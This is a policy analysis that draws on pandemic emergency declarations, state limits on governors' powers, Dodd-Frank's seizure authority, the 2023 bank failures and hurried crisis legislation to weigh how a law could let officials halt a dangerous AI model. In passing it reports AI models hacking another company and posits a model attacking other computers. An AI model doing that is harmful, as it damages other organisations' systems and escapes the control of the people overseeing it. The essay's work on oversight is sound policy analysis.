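Comparisons between countries come closer to testing the law itself. In *This time is different*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) scored national constitutions on how easy it is to declare a state of emergency and how much power the government gains afterward. The first score depends on who may declare an emergency, who must approve it and what grounds the constitution allows. The second covers powers such as censoring the media or dissolving parliament. The main analysis used daily data for 158 countries until May 10, 2020, by which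 time 99 governments had declared an emergency.

Governments that stood to gain more power from declaring a state of emergency were much more likely to declare one. How easy it was to declare one had no clear effect in the main analysis, which is mildly encouraging for proposals that an AI law require several officials to agree. But the estimate was imprecise, and in another version of the model, ease appeared to matter more in democracies, so such checks could still cause delay.

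Some governments acted without declaring an emergency. India, for example, imposed a strict national lockdown through executive decrees. Among democracies whose leaders had little power to rule by decree, 79 percent declared an emergency, compared with 41 to 60 percent of those whose leaders had more. Officials who already have a convenient power may never use a carefully designed emergency law.

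Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries with more recorded infections were significantly more likely to declare an emergency, which contradicts their conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant to these decisions. Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues (2020), however, found no significant link with deaths in *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19*, and they report that using infections instead made no difference. They studied 180 countries from January 1 to June 12, 2020, and found that 101 had declared an emergency because of COVID-19, 50 of them before any local deaths.

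Lundgren and colleagues also tested whether countries that were better prepared for a pandemic relied less on emergency powers. The relationship went in that direction but was not statistically significant. They found stronger evidence that countries were more likely to declare an emergency if others in their region had done so, and that weak democracies were more likely to declare one than either strong democracies or dictatorships.

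None of these studies measured whether standby powers saved lives in the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt cite their earlier work on natural disasters, which found that more people died where constitutions gave the government more emergency power, even after accounting for the type of disaster and the number of people affected. This might be because governments misuse the power, but it seems at least as likely that countries with weak institutions tend both to write sweeping emergency clauses and to handle disasters badly.

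### Powers without tests, masks or money

Legal powers could not make up for gaps in the US health system, and for most of February 2020 the emergency rules on testing made it harder to find out where the virus was. The first test kits that the CDC sent to state laboratories that month had a faulty component. An emergency declaration the same month let the Food and Drug Administration authorize new tests quickly, but it also meant that hospital laboratories needed authorization for tests they had designed themselves, which the agency did not normally require. The agency relaxed the rule on February 29.

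Supplies and money were also short. In March 2020, federal health officials estimated that the national stockpile held about 1 percent of the masks the country would need in a severe pandemic. The law behind section 319 had created an emergency fund that officials could use only after a declaration, but Congress had left it nearly empty for years.

An agency with the power to halt an AI model would need computers to run the model and staff who can examine it. Without them, the agency would have to rely on the company's own tests, and a reviewing judge would have little other evidence. The FRONTIER Act's 30-day deadline for a hearing would leave too little time to hire a team and teach it how a frontier model works.

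### How legislatures took powers back

At the start of 2021, almost all 50 states were still under a state of emergency, as Deere noted in a law review article on governors' orders. Legislators responded with 1,531 bills on emergency health authority between January 2021 and May 20, 2022, of which 191 became law, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research at Temple University. Sixty-five of the new laws, in 25 states, limited emergency authority, while 17, in 12 states, strengthened public health.

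Counts of the states that cut back emergency powers vary with what each author includes. Davis and colleagues found that in 2021, 15 states passed laws on governors' emergency powers and 21 on the powers of health officials. In *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (2026), Schwab counts 16 states that reduced governors' powers, which together have about 43 percent of the U.S. population. His count includes Michigan, where the state supreme court made the change.

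The most common measures were time limits and a requirement that legislators approve any extension. Montana limited a governor's emergency to 21 days and Kentucky to 30, unless the legislature extended it. Wyoming set a 10-day limit on orders restricting people's movements or activities. Pennsylvania's legislature avoided the governor's veto by proposing a 21-day limit as a constitutional amendment, which voters approved in May 2021 by about 52 to 48 percent. Legislators promptly used their new power to end the governor's COVID-19 emergency.

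Under these laws, an emergency ends unless legislators act to continue it, whereas the older rule let it continue unless they stopped it. Before the pandemic, at least 41 states and territories gave legislators some role, usually the power to end an emergency, according to Davis and colleagues. Only about ten went further, for example by requiring legislators to approve an extension.

Other devices were more specific:

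- Ohio's legislature can cancel a health order by itself, and officials may not issue a similar one for 60 days.
- Kansas gave a council of legislative leaders the power to revoke orders.
- A Florida agency must file an emergency order with a state hearings office within three days, or the order is void.
- Texas removed the governor's power to close businesses in a disaster and left it to the legislature.
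- Arizona barred agencies from revoking a business's license over disease unless clear and convincing evidence shows that the business actually caused transmission.

Arizona's rule would be close to useless in an AI law because it requires proof that a particular business has already done harm, and officials would want to halt a dangerous model before it does harm. Florida's filing rule would be easy to copy and would cost almost nothing.

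Partisanship explains some of the reaction. Schwab notes that Republican legislatures worked to restrict Democratic governors in Pennsylvania, Kentucky, Kansas, Michigan and Wisconsin. The Network for Public Health Law's *Proposed Limits on Public Health Authority* (2021) blames a national campaign by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills. But Ohio's Republican legislature overrode a Republican governor's veto, so dislike of the other party cannot fully explain the reaction. Using laws designed for short disasters over a long period would have caused conflict anyway.

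Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, thinks the new limits on emergency powers went too far. He gives the example of a tornado in Kentucky, where recovery could stall after 30 days if a part-time legislature did not return to approve an extension. He would instead require the legislature to meet automatically once an emergency begins, and let it change individual orders without ending the whole emergency. He acknowledges that researchers have not yet tested whether the limits have slowed any response.

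The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to adopt, wrote a model act in 2023 to standardize rules for time limits, renewal and reporting. Schwab says no state legislature has taken it up. The 2001 model act was written when Americans largely agreed about the threat, and within about two years 22 states had passed at least part of it.

### How an AI halt would differ

A halt order should be much easier to enforce than a stay-at-home order, at least until someone publishes a model's weights. A stay-at-home order depends on millions of people obeying it for weeks, and the police can check on very few of them. A halt order would apply to a few companies with known offices and data centers and a great deal to lose. It would also leave people free to work, worship and send their children to school, so it might not provoke the kind of anger that led states to cut back emergency powers.

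But opposition to an AI halt would be better organized. The cost of closing businesses fell on millions of owners and workers, while most of the direct cost of an AI halt would fall on companies that can afford lawyers and lobbyists from the first day. If the order covered a widely used model, its users would also side with the companies, so an order against an unreleased model would probably be easier to sustain.

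By late March 2020, anyone could follow the number of deaths and see that hospitals were filling up, whereas the best evidence of a dangerous AI model might be a test result that only its developer has. Governors also had political cover because most of them acted within days of each other. A cabinet secretary deciding whether to halt an AI model would probably have to act first, on evidence the public could not see, and over the objections of a company that said the danger was exaggerated. A standby law would help a secretary who was willing to do that, but COVID-19 gives little reason to think it would make a reluctant one act. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty for outside auditors might help more, because a secretary who ignored a written warning would later have to explain why.

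Time limits also need to suit the order's purpose. Ten days would be enough to stop a model that is attacking other computers and for a court to take a first look at the order, but rarely enough to find out why the model attacked. A developer that expected the order to lapse would also have little reason to help. Section 319 has the opposite flaw, since one official can renew an emergency declaration indefinitely on the same facts. The FRONTIER Act falls between the two, because each renewal needs a new finding, although the same Secretary makes every one. A drafter who wanted a stronger check could let the Secretary renew once and then require a vote of Congress. Schwab's worry about part-time legislatures would apply less to Congress, which meets for most of the year, but a deadlocked Congress would end the halt whether or not the model was safe.

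## What financial-crisis laws offer as a model

American financial law already contains a standby power that officials can use against a single company, even if it objects. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Orderly Liquidation Authority, which lets the federal government seize a failing financial company and wind it up outside the bankruptcy courts.

In 2008, officials could either let a failing financial firm go bankrupt or rescue it with public money. They let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, which set off a panic, and they rescued other firms. Congress created the authority to give officials an alternative. It covers mainly financial companies, including those that own banks, but not insured banks themselves.

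### How the government can seize a financial company

To start the process, at least two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's governors must vote to recommend the seizure in writing. At least two-thirds of the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and takes over failed banks, must do the same. For a brokerage, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes in place of the FDIC.

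The Treasury Secretary then consults the President and decides whether seven things are true, which the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* lists:

- The company is in default or in danger of default.
- Its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm financial stability.
- No private solution, such as a buyer, could prevent the default.
- The effect on creditors, shareholders and others is appropriate, given the benefit to financial stability.
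- A seizure would prevent or reduce the harm, considering its cost to taxpayers and whether it would encourage risk-taking.
- A regulator has ordered the company to convert certain debts into shares.
- The company meets the law's definition of a financial company.

The law also defines "danger of default". A company qualifies, for example, if it will probably owe more than it owns or be unable to pay its bills. This is a forecast, as a finding about an AI model often would be, but it is about amounts of money.

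If the company's directors consent, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver, which gives the FDIC control of the company. If they refuse, the Secretary files a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington. The U.S. Code gives the court 24 hours to rule, after a confidential hearing at which the company may object. The judge may review only the first and last findings on the list, and only to decide whether they are "arbitrary and capricious." Under that lenient test, a decision needs a reasonable basis but does not have to be right. If the judge rules against the Secretary, the Secretary can amend the petition and refile it immediately. If the judge has not ruled after 24 hours, the government wins automatically.

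No court may suspend the seizure during an appeal, and the appeals court can consider only the same two findings. Anyone who recklessly reveals the petition can go to prison for up to five years. The receivership lasts three years but can be extended twice, by a year each time, and longer if needed to finish lawsuits.

The Secretary must explain the decision to congressional leaders within 24 hours of appointing the receiver. Lawmakers could easily add that rule to the AI Kill Switch Act, which sets no deadline for its report to Congress. They could also adapt the third finding by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to determine that nothing the company has offered to do would be enough.

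### Living wills and shutdown plans

A large bank can have hundreds of subsidiaries, and officials cannot learn how they fit together in a weekend. Dodd-Frank therefore requires large financial companies to file "living wills," plans for how they could fail without bringing down others. The plans are written for an ordinary bankruptcy, so that the government would need its power to seize a company only if bankruptcy would not work.

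The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025) that 79 companies had to file plans at the last count. If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC agree that a flaw could make a plan unworkable, the company generally has 90 days to fix it. If it doesn't, they can impose stricter financial rules, and after another two years they can make it sell parts of its business.

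Regulators found 18 serious flaws in the 2015 plans of five of the largest U.S. banks, but none in that group's later plans. Lesser weaknesses fell from 58 in the first round to 4 in 2023. The plans may have improved, or the banks may have learned how to satisfy reviewers. None of these banks has failed since, so nobody knows whether the plans would work.

In June 2026, FDIC chair Travis Hill proposed replacing banks' long narratives with fast access to operating data during a failure, according to *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* (Sanneh, 2026). The agency then proposed reducing the planning requirements for big banks, which drew a mixed reaction, according to *FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering* (Bautzer, 2026). Whatever the merits of the cuts, Hill is right that officials in an emergency need operating data more than long narratives.

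The AI counterpart would be a tested shutdown plan. It would list every data center that runs a model, everyone who holds a copy of the weights, the employees who could stop the model at any hour, and the customers, such as hospitals, that would need a replacement first. The company would rehearse the plan while a regulator watched, perhaps by moving some real customers to an older model for an hour. A rehearsal might reveal that a business partner runs its own copy of the model and that nobody has the partner's night-time phone number.

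Homeland Security could require such plans in its rules under the AI Kill Switch Act. The plans would also address the lack of technical means that Perez found in incidents involving AI agents. But a plan that explains how to turn off a major AI service would be valuable to attackers, so the company should keep the full version and let officials inspect it on its premises.

### What regulators did in March 2023

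No Treasury Secretary has ever used the Orderly Liquidation Authority. The Congressional Research Service noted this in 2018, and officials did not use it in March 2023 either, when two of the 30 largest U.S. banks failed within days of each other.

California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, and New York's closed Signature Bank that Sunday. About 88 percent of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and 67 percent at Signature were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. Regulators feared that uninsured depositors at other banks would withdraw theirs too.

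The FDIC must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, so uninsured depositors often lose money. The systemic risk exception lifts that rule. It requires the same two-thirds votes of the Federal Reserve and FDIC boards, followed by a determination by the Treasury Secretary in consultation with the President, but no court approval. Both boards voted unanimously, and the Secretary made a separate determination for each bank on Sunday, March 12. The process took "roughly 2 days," according to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025).

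The FDIC protected every depositor at both banks. It expects this to cost $16.7 billion and charged 110 other banks to cover the loss, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). Withdrawals from banks outside the 25 largest slowed within a week and stabilized the week after. GAO thinks the decision probably helped, but it cannot tell what would have happened otherwise. The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility that officials were too quick to intervene and that other banks could have survived on their own.

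The Orderly Liquidation Authority was poorly suited to the failures of Signature and Silicon Valley Bank. It does not cover insured banks, and Signature had no parent company. Silicon Valley Bank did have a parent, but the government could have seized that company only if its ordinary bankruptcy would have seriously harmed financial stability. FDIC officials told GAO that a regional bank's parent generally owns little besides the bank that could cause such harm. Congress had prepared for another Lehman Brothers, but the next crisis came from depositors at mid-sized banks. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Sixth Report Pursuant to Section 202(e)* (2025) concludes that significant gaps remain for such banks and for newer kinds of financial company. An AI law could also fail to cover the emergency that occurs. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing might have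 kept it from applying to the Hugging Face hack.

The weekend is good evidence that two boards and a cabinet secretary can agree quickly. However, their decision protected depositors, which few people involved had a reason to oppose. An AI company facing the loss of its main product would fight the decision. The approvals may also become less independent of one another. Labonte (2025) notes that President Trump and a majority of the Supreme Court have taken steps that may weaken the independence of federal agencies.

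Officials have used the systemic risk exception six times, five of them in 2008 and 2009. The Congressional Research Service says that Congress clearly meant it for failed banks, but that officials used it to justify two programs open to healthy banks. Dodd-Frank then limited it to banks that the FDIC has already taken over. *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion* (Skinner, 2025) argues that the 2023 guarantees still went against what Congress intended.

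### Limits on the Federal Reserve's emergency lending

On the same Sunday, the Federal Reserve created an emergency program that offered banks loans of up to a year. The Fed relied on section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which it had used in 2008 to lend to individual companies such as the insurer AIG. Dodd-Frank ended that practice. An emergency program must now be open to a broad group of borrowers, exclude insolvent ones, protect taxpayers from losses and have the Treasury Secretary's approval.

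These limits have not stopped the Federal Reserve from acting. It lent heavily during COVID-19, and the 2023 program had about $74 billion in outstanding loans by April 19, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation*. This suggests that Congress can narrow an emergency power without making it useless, which is encouraging for supporters of strict conditions in an AI halt law.

The most useful limit in financial-crisis laws is that a lending program must be open to many borrowers, which makes it hard for officials to rescue a favored company. An AI law could not easily copy this limit, because a halt order will often have to single out one company when only its model is dangerous. The closest substitute might be to require officials to publish their reasons and apply them to any similar model. A company could then object that officials had ignored the same problem at a competitor.

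### The constitutional dispute over the 24-hour review

Thomas Merrill, a law professor at Columbia, told a House subcommittee in 2013 that the court procedure for seizing a company under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act was probably unconstitutional in several ways. His statement, *Constitutional Problems Associated with Dodd-Frank Title II* (Merrill, 2013), begins with due process. In an emergency, the government may take property first and hold a hearing soon afterward. Title II instead puts the hearing first but makes it so short and secret that it means little. Creditors and employees are not told about it.

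Merrill also argued that the law misuses the courts by making judges approve a decision they have no real chance to examine. He objected to the prison sentence on free-speech grounds, because it could punish a company's officers for truthfully saying that the government was suing the company. He worried that anyone who wanted to stop a seizure would raise all these objections at the worst possible moment, and that the delay could cause the panic the law was meant to prevent.

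Representative Al Green defended the law at the same hearing, recorded in the House Financial Services Committee's *Examining Constitutional Deficiencies and Legal Uncertainties in the Dodd-Frank Act* (2014). He pointed out that it does provide for judicial review and that no court had found it unconstitutional. C. Boyden Gray, a former White House counsel, answered that the critics had not yet had their day in court.

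The courts did not decide the question in 2015 either. Eleven states had challenged the authority, partly on due process grounds, but a federal appeals court ruled that their claim was premature and that they lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury needed to sue (Justia's *State Nat'l Bank of Big Spring v. Lew* (2015)). The states could sue again if the government used the authority and harmed them, according to Holland & Knight (2015). Green's second point is therefore weak, because courts have avoided deciding the question.

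A better defense of the procedure is that a public hearing would alert creditors, who would pull out their money and cause the company to collapse. Merrill accepted this and proposed that the government appoint the receiver immediately and that the courts then conduct a full review, with no limit on the issues or the time. He admitted that judges would be reluctant to undo a seizure once it had begun.

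Merrill's solution would suit AI better than it suits banking. Secrecy matters less for AI, because news that officials are worried about a model does not usually make it more dangerous, although it might prompt someone to copy the weights. Unlike a liquidated company, a wrongly halted one could turn its model back on, though it would lose revenue and customers. An order that took effect at once, with full court review starting within days, would be as fast as the 24-hour procedure and much fairer. Adding automatic approval would only make it look as if a judge had agreed. The AI Kill Switch Act is closer to immediate orders with prompt review than the FRONTIER Act, which can keep most claims out of court for 45 days.

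### Why a bank is easier to judge than an AI model

Bank regulators begin an emergency with far more information than an AI agency would have. They station examiners at the largest banks, and during the weekend of March 10 they collected real-time figures on withdrawals from banks across the country. If a seizure reached court, both sides could argue over what the company owned and owed, but there is no comparable measure of how close an AI model is to causing a disaster.

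Good data did not prevent the failures, though. GAO notes that the FDIC had repeatedly found weaknesses since 2018 in how Signature planned for a cash shortage. Treasury staff relied partly on bank filings from December 31, by then ten weeks old.

Bank regulators also had a deadline, because customers could resume withdrawing money on Monday morning. An official worried about an AI model might have no deadline, and could keep finding reasons to wait for another test.

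### What sixteen years without use can prove

The Orderly Liquidation Authority may have gone unused because it works as a deterrent. Managers who would lose their jobs in a liquidation, and creditors who would lose their money, have reason to be careful. Or no suitable case may have come up, or officials may prefer to rescue a large company rather than liquidate it. Credit rating agencies seem to have suspected early on that officials would choose a rescue. Representative Patrick McHenry said at a 2013 hearing that two agencies still gave the eight largest banks higher ratings partly because the government might bail them out. The authority's lack of use doesn't show which explanation is right or whether a seizure would go well.

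Three presidents have left this power unused, which is some evidence against the fear that officials will abuse any power they have. But it is a poor tool for pressuring anyone, because it destroys the company and needs so many approvals. Officials would be much more tempted to misuse a halt order that one secretary could issue and lift on the same day.

An agency that waits years to use an emergency power can let its preparations slip. In 2023, thirteen years after Dodd-Frank passed, the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had not consistently focused on preparing to use the authority, and made 17 recommendations. By March 2025 the FDIC had fully carried out seven, according to GAO, and its officials warned that planned staff cuts might delay the rest. An agency responsible for halting AI development would face the same temptation to move people to more immediate work. The FDIC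 set up a program of readiness exercises only in response to the inspector general's criticism, so Congress could require the AI agency to hold a full exercise every year and report what went wrong.

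## Laws written before a crisis and laws written during one

Congress could wait until a dangerous AI model appears and then pass a law to stop it. Until then, there would be no standby power for anyone to neglect or abuse. Legislatures have passed some very powerful laws during crises, including one that American lawmakers received and passed on the same day.

### Four laws passed in a hurry

Michigan closed its banks on February 14, 1933, and depositors across the country rushed to withdraw cash. On March 5, the day after he took office, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered every bank in the country to close. Congress met on March 9 and passed the Emergency Banking Act that evening. The Senate approved it by 73 to 7, and the House by a voice vote after less than two hours, according to Financial History (2023). HeinOnline's *A New Deal on Banking Reform* (2023) notes that there had been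 no time to print copies of the bill.

The act approved Roosevelt's order retroactively and let presidents control bank transactions and gold in any national emergency they declared. The rescue worked, and by the end of March the public had returned about two-thirds of the cash it had withdrawn. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) gives much of the credit to a provision for emergency currency, which in effect guaranteed every deposit in a reopened bank. But the president's new power over transactions had no end date, and Congress did not confine it to wartime until 1977.

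The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Eight days after the attacks, the Bush administration had sent Congress proposals that included a power to detain any foreigner indefinitely on national security grounds, without review by a judge (*Recent Action on the USA PATRIOT Act*, Congressional Digest, 2005). *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule, 2008) recounts how a House committee with a Republican majority rebelled. The final law limited detention without charge to seven days and allowed court review, but it still greatly expanded the government's search and surveillance powers.

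House Republicans insisted on a sunset for many of the Patriot Act's most disputed powers, but it had little effect. According to *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society*, Congress made most of those powers permanent in 2006, after a debate in which the administration gave almost no details of how it had used them.

Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked for a bank rescue on September 19, 2008, four days after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. In a proposal of about three pages, he requested $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, under terms that would have barred courts from reviewing his decisions. The House rejected an expanded bill by 228 to 205 on September 29, and the Dow Jones index fell 778 points. The Senate added tax breaks to win votes, and the bill became law on October 3.

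Congress had added audits, some court review and a chance to block the second half of the money. Posner and Vermeule point out in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* that it had also given the Treasury more power than Paulson requested. The Treasury could buy almost any financial instrument. It soon dropped the mortgage plan and bought shares in banks, and in December it used the money to rescue carmakers, although a bill to authorize that had just failed. The broad wording let officials abandon a plan that wasn't going to work, but also carry out a rescue that Congress had declined to approve.

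Britain passed its Coronavirus Act, a bill of more than 300 pages, in six days, from March 19 to March 25, 2020. It let officials postpone elections and detain people who might be infectious. It had a two-year limit from the start, and under pressure from members of Parliament the government added a vote in the House of Commons every six months. Haste caused confusion about what the act covered. Prosecutors reviewed the first 44 charges under it and found that all 44 were wrong. Most of the temporary powers expired on schedule in March 2022.

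### The standby law that Britain didn't use

Britain already had a general standby law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations on almost any subject if the need is urgent and existing law might be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

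Ministers argued that the 2004 act's urgency test was not met because they had seen the epidemic coming early enough to pass an ordinary bill. Many lawyers disagreed. The decision not to use the 2004 act looks less principled given that ministers imposed the lockdown in England under a 1984 public health law instead of the new act. The 1984 law gave them 28 days before Parliament had to vote and set no limit on how long the rules could last.

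Ministers had two standby laws and chose the one that restricted them less. An American president could do the same unless Congress made its AI halt law exclusive, as the FRONTIER Act is meant to do.

### Theories of emergency power

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposed emergency powers to detain suspects after a terrorist attack, with rules that would make those powers hard to extend. The president could act alone for one week, or two if Congress was not in session. Congress could then extend the emergency for two or three months by majority vote. The next two months would require 60 percent of the vote, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. Opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees, which would have immediate access to all documents.

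The rising thresholds are based on the assumption that the need for emergency powers declines as panic fades and the police catch up, but a dangerous AI model doesn't become safer over time. After about seven months, 21 of 100 senators could end the halt even if every test showed the model was still as dangerous. The thresholds would make more sense for a halt to the whole industry, because the harm it caused would grow every month and officials might be tempted to make it permanent. Ackerman's committees would be more useful for AI in general. Much of the evidence against a model may be secret, and opposition members who had read it could support a justified halt or expose a weak one.

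Posner and Vermeule expect much less of Congress. Before a crisis, nobody knows who would gain from an emergency law, so no group of legislators pushes hard for it. Once the crisis begins, Congress is too slow and knows too little to manage it. Presidents therefore stretch old laws first and ask for new powers later. Congress trims the request but grants most of it. Posner and Vermeule conclude that legislators and judges have little choice but to trust the executive.

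This is a good description of what usually happens. The Commerce Department's use of export law against Anthropic in June 2026 fits the first stage well. It is less convincing as advice about AI, because the company that built a model knows the most about it, and the executive may not know much more than Congress does.

The argument also involves comparing the president with a Congress that starts work during a crisis. With a standby law, the president could act as quickly, under limits that Congress had time to consider. Posner and Vermeule doubt that such limits restrain presidents. They note that Congress passed several laws to restrain presidents after the Watergate scandal and then lacked the will to enforce them. An AI halt law should therefore not depend on Congress to object. A company ordered to halt would have the money and the motive to enforce the limits, if the law let it go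 to court quickly.

In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) suggested that officials facing a catastrophe could break the law, admit it openly and seek approval afterward. If the public or the legislature refused, the officials could be punished. Gross wanted this uncertainty to make officials think hard before acting illegally. He also hoped that keeping extreme measures out of the law would stop them from becoming normal.

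The bank closures of 1933 are a partial test. President Herbert Hoover's advisers had urged him to restrict withdrawals under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy. His attorney general doubted that a court would accept this unless Congress approved it afterward, according to the Cato Institute. Hoover held back because he had lost the election and could not count on Congress. Roosevelt used the same law to close the banks and had Congress's approval within four days. Unlike the officials Gross had in mind, Roosevelt claimed to be acting legally. Still, the legal uncertainty stopped Hoover and hardly slowed Roosevelt because Roosevelt had more support in Congress, which had little to do with how badly the country needed the measure.

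Gross's model would be especially weak against an AI company. A cabinet secretary can't shut down an AI system alone and would need the company to comply. The company's lawyers would tell it to ignore an order that the government admitted was illegal, and a judge would probably agree with them within days. The government would then have to give up or send armed officers to a data center.

### How many days each route takes

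Suppose an AI model becomes dangerous on day 0 and will cause a disaster on day 30. To prevent the disaster, someone must detect the danger, Congress must write and pass a law if none exists, and the government must issue an order and make sure the company obeys it. If the order and compliance take three days, 27 days remain for detecting the danger and passing any law that is needed. The table shows the latest day on which someone could detect the danger and still leave time for the remaining steps, both in this case and when the disaster comes on day 300.

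| Route | Days to write and pass a law | Latest detection, 30-day danger | Latest detection, 300-day danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby law already in force | 0 | Day 27 | Day 297 |
| Ready draft, at the speed of the 1933 act | 1 | Day 26 | Day 296 |
| Ready draft, at the speed of the Coronavirus Act | 6 | Day 21 | Day 291 |
| New bill, at the speed of the 2008 rescue | 18 | Day 9 | Day 279 |
| New bill, at the speed of the PATRIOT Act | 45 | Too late from the start | Day 252 |

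A standby law makes little difference against the slow danger. Congress could stop it even by acting only as fast as it did on the PATRIOT Act, as long as someone noticed the danger in the first eight months. Against the fast danger, a standby law leaves three times as long for detection as a law passed at the speed of the 2008 rescue. No law would help against a danger that took only hours, because issuing and enforcing the order would take too long.

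These figures are optimistic because they assume that Congress starts work as soon as someone detects the danger. In all four crises, the public could already see the harm. A worrying test result at an AI company might not prompt Congress to act at all. The AI Kill Switch Act spent four months in committee even after OpenAI's models had hacked another company.

The choice of cases also overstates how reliably legislatures act in a crisis, because these crises are famous partly for the laws they produced. The failed carmaker bill of 2008 was also an emergency request, but few people remember it. Vermeule cites a study by the economist Matthew Kahn of votes in Congress after environmental disasters such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Kahn found that legislators were less likely to support bills tied to a highly publicized disaster, partly because those bills were more extreme. An AI disaster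 might resemble an oil spill more than a bank panic, since the proposed law would restrict an industry rather than rescue one.

Bjørnskov and Voigt count at least 137 countries that declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. A fair comparison would include the less famous of these emergencies, including those in which officials used existing powers and needed no new law. Until someone makes that comparison, the speeds in the table are closer to the fastest a legislature can act than to its usual speed.

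### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting until a crisis is that Congress would know what emergency it faced. A halt law written today might target the wrong one, as Dodd-Frank did before the bank failures of 2023. Waiting would also leave officials with no standing power to misuse in the meantime.

Vermeule adds that a frightened legislature does not automatically give the president whatever he wants. The public blames presidents for disasters more than it blames individual legislators, so a president may be in more of a hurry than they are and have to make concessions. Three days after September 11, Congress refused to authorize force against all future "terrorism or aggression" and limited the authorization to those behind the attacks and anyone who harbored them.

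But presidents still came out of these crises with far more power than before. Legislators who act early also don't know which party will hold the White House or which company will receive the first order, so they have a reason to write fair rules. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* similarly argues that people should design AI laws assuming their allies will not always be in power.

Waiting could also make a halt harder. Barnett warns that society may come to depend on AI and that AI companies may gain political influence. He thinks governments might not recognize the point of no return when they reach it, so they could not safely plan to act just before it.

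Congress could combine the two approaches. A standby law could authorize a halt of, for example, 60 days, which is longer than Congress took to pass any of the three American laws. The order would stop the immediate danger, and Congress could use the time to write a law for the danger that had appeared. Officials would have much less standing power than if they could renew the order indefinitely, as they could under the FRONTIER Act.

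### Drafts kept in a drawer

Lawmakers could also draft a law now and pass it only when they need it. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, recommend such "off-the-shelf" texts for international agreements on AI. Their example is an American-led draft on phasing down coolant gases, which was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues advise governments to settle a text's purpose and scope in advance and write the rest in modules they can adapt to the crisis.

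In addition to drafts, their paper, published by the British policy institute Chatham House, recommends that each country have contingency powers that take effect automatically when a defined trigger occurs, subject to review by the courts. Such powers are close to a standby law, although automatic activation would be risky for AI if the trigger were as loose as some of those in the AI Kill Switch Act.

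Many laws that seem to come from a crisis began as older drafts. Greene's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933* says that Hoover's Treasury staff prepared the 1933 banking bill, although HeinOnline describes three days of furious writing after Roosevelt took office. Both accounts may be right, because officials from the two administrations worked on the bill together. In April 2008, two Treasury officials outlined a bank rescue in a memo called "Break the Glass." The Coronavirus Act grew out of a draft bill for an influenza pandemic.

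Having a draft ready before a crisis saves little time, because most of the delay comes after the bill reaches Congress. In 2008, the administration made its request four days after Lehman's bankruptcy, and Congress took another 14 days to pass the law. In 2001, the request came eight days after the September 11 attacks, and Congress took another 37 days. The greater benefit of a draft is that legislators, companies and outside lawyers can find its mistakes beforehand, which nobody could do with a bill that Congress had no time to print.

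The two House bills of July 2026 could serve as drafts for an AI halt, but someone would have to keep them current, especially the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold. Congress could also adopt a rule guaranteeing a vote on a halt bill within five days of the president's request. With a ready draft and this rule, officials would have until day 22 to detect the 30-day danger. If Congress moved only as fast as it did in 2008, they would have until day 9. The rule could not guarantee that the bill would pass, and the House rejected the 2008 bill on its first vote.

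## Orders that take effect at once in regulated industries

American regulators can close a nuclear plant or ground a fleet of airliners without a new law or a judge's permission. Congress has given several agencies the power to issue immediately effective orders, which a company must obey before it gets a hearing. Some agencies have issued hundreds of these orders in a single year, so the government has far more experience with them than with laws for national emergencies.

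### Five agencies that act first

| Target | Decider | Legal threshold | Hearing or review | Who can lift the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear license | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | "public health, safety, or interest so requires," or a willful violation | 20 days to demand a hearing, which has no fixed date | The commission |
| Aircraft fleet | Head of the Federal Aviation Administration | "an emergency exists related to safety in air commerce" | Agency must begin a proceeding immediately; 60 days to petition an appeals court | The agency or the court |
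| Mine | A federal inspector | "an imminent danger exists" | 30 days to seek expedited review | An inspector or an independent commission |
| Registration to handle controlled drugs | Drug Enforcement Administration | "an imminent danger to the public health or safety" | Normally at least 30 days after notice, or sooner on request | The agency or a court |
| Bank | The bank's federal regulator | "likely to cause insolvency or significant dissipation of assets or earnings," among other grounds | Normally 30 to 60 days after notice; 10 days to ask a court for relief | The regulator or a court |

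Nuclear companies have the least chance of quick relief. Under *Orders*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, a company can ask a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hearing officer to set aside an order's immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error." The company must present evidence first, but NRC staff must then persuade the officer that adequate evidence supports the order, as the agency clarified in an amendment (NRC, 2015). The officer can't suspend the order while deciding, and even if the company wins, the order stays in force until the commissioners decide otherwise. The FRONTIER Act would use the same "adequate evidence" test at its hearings on AI models.

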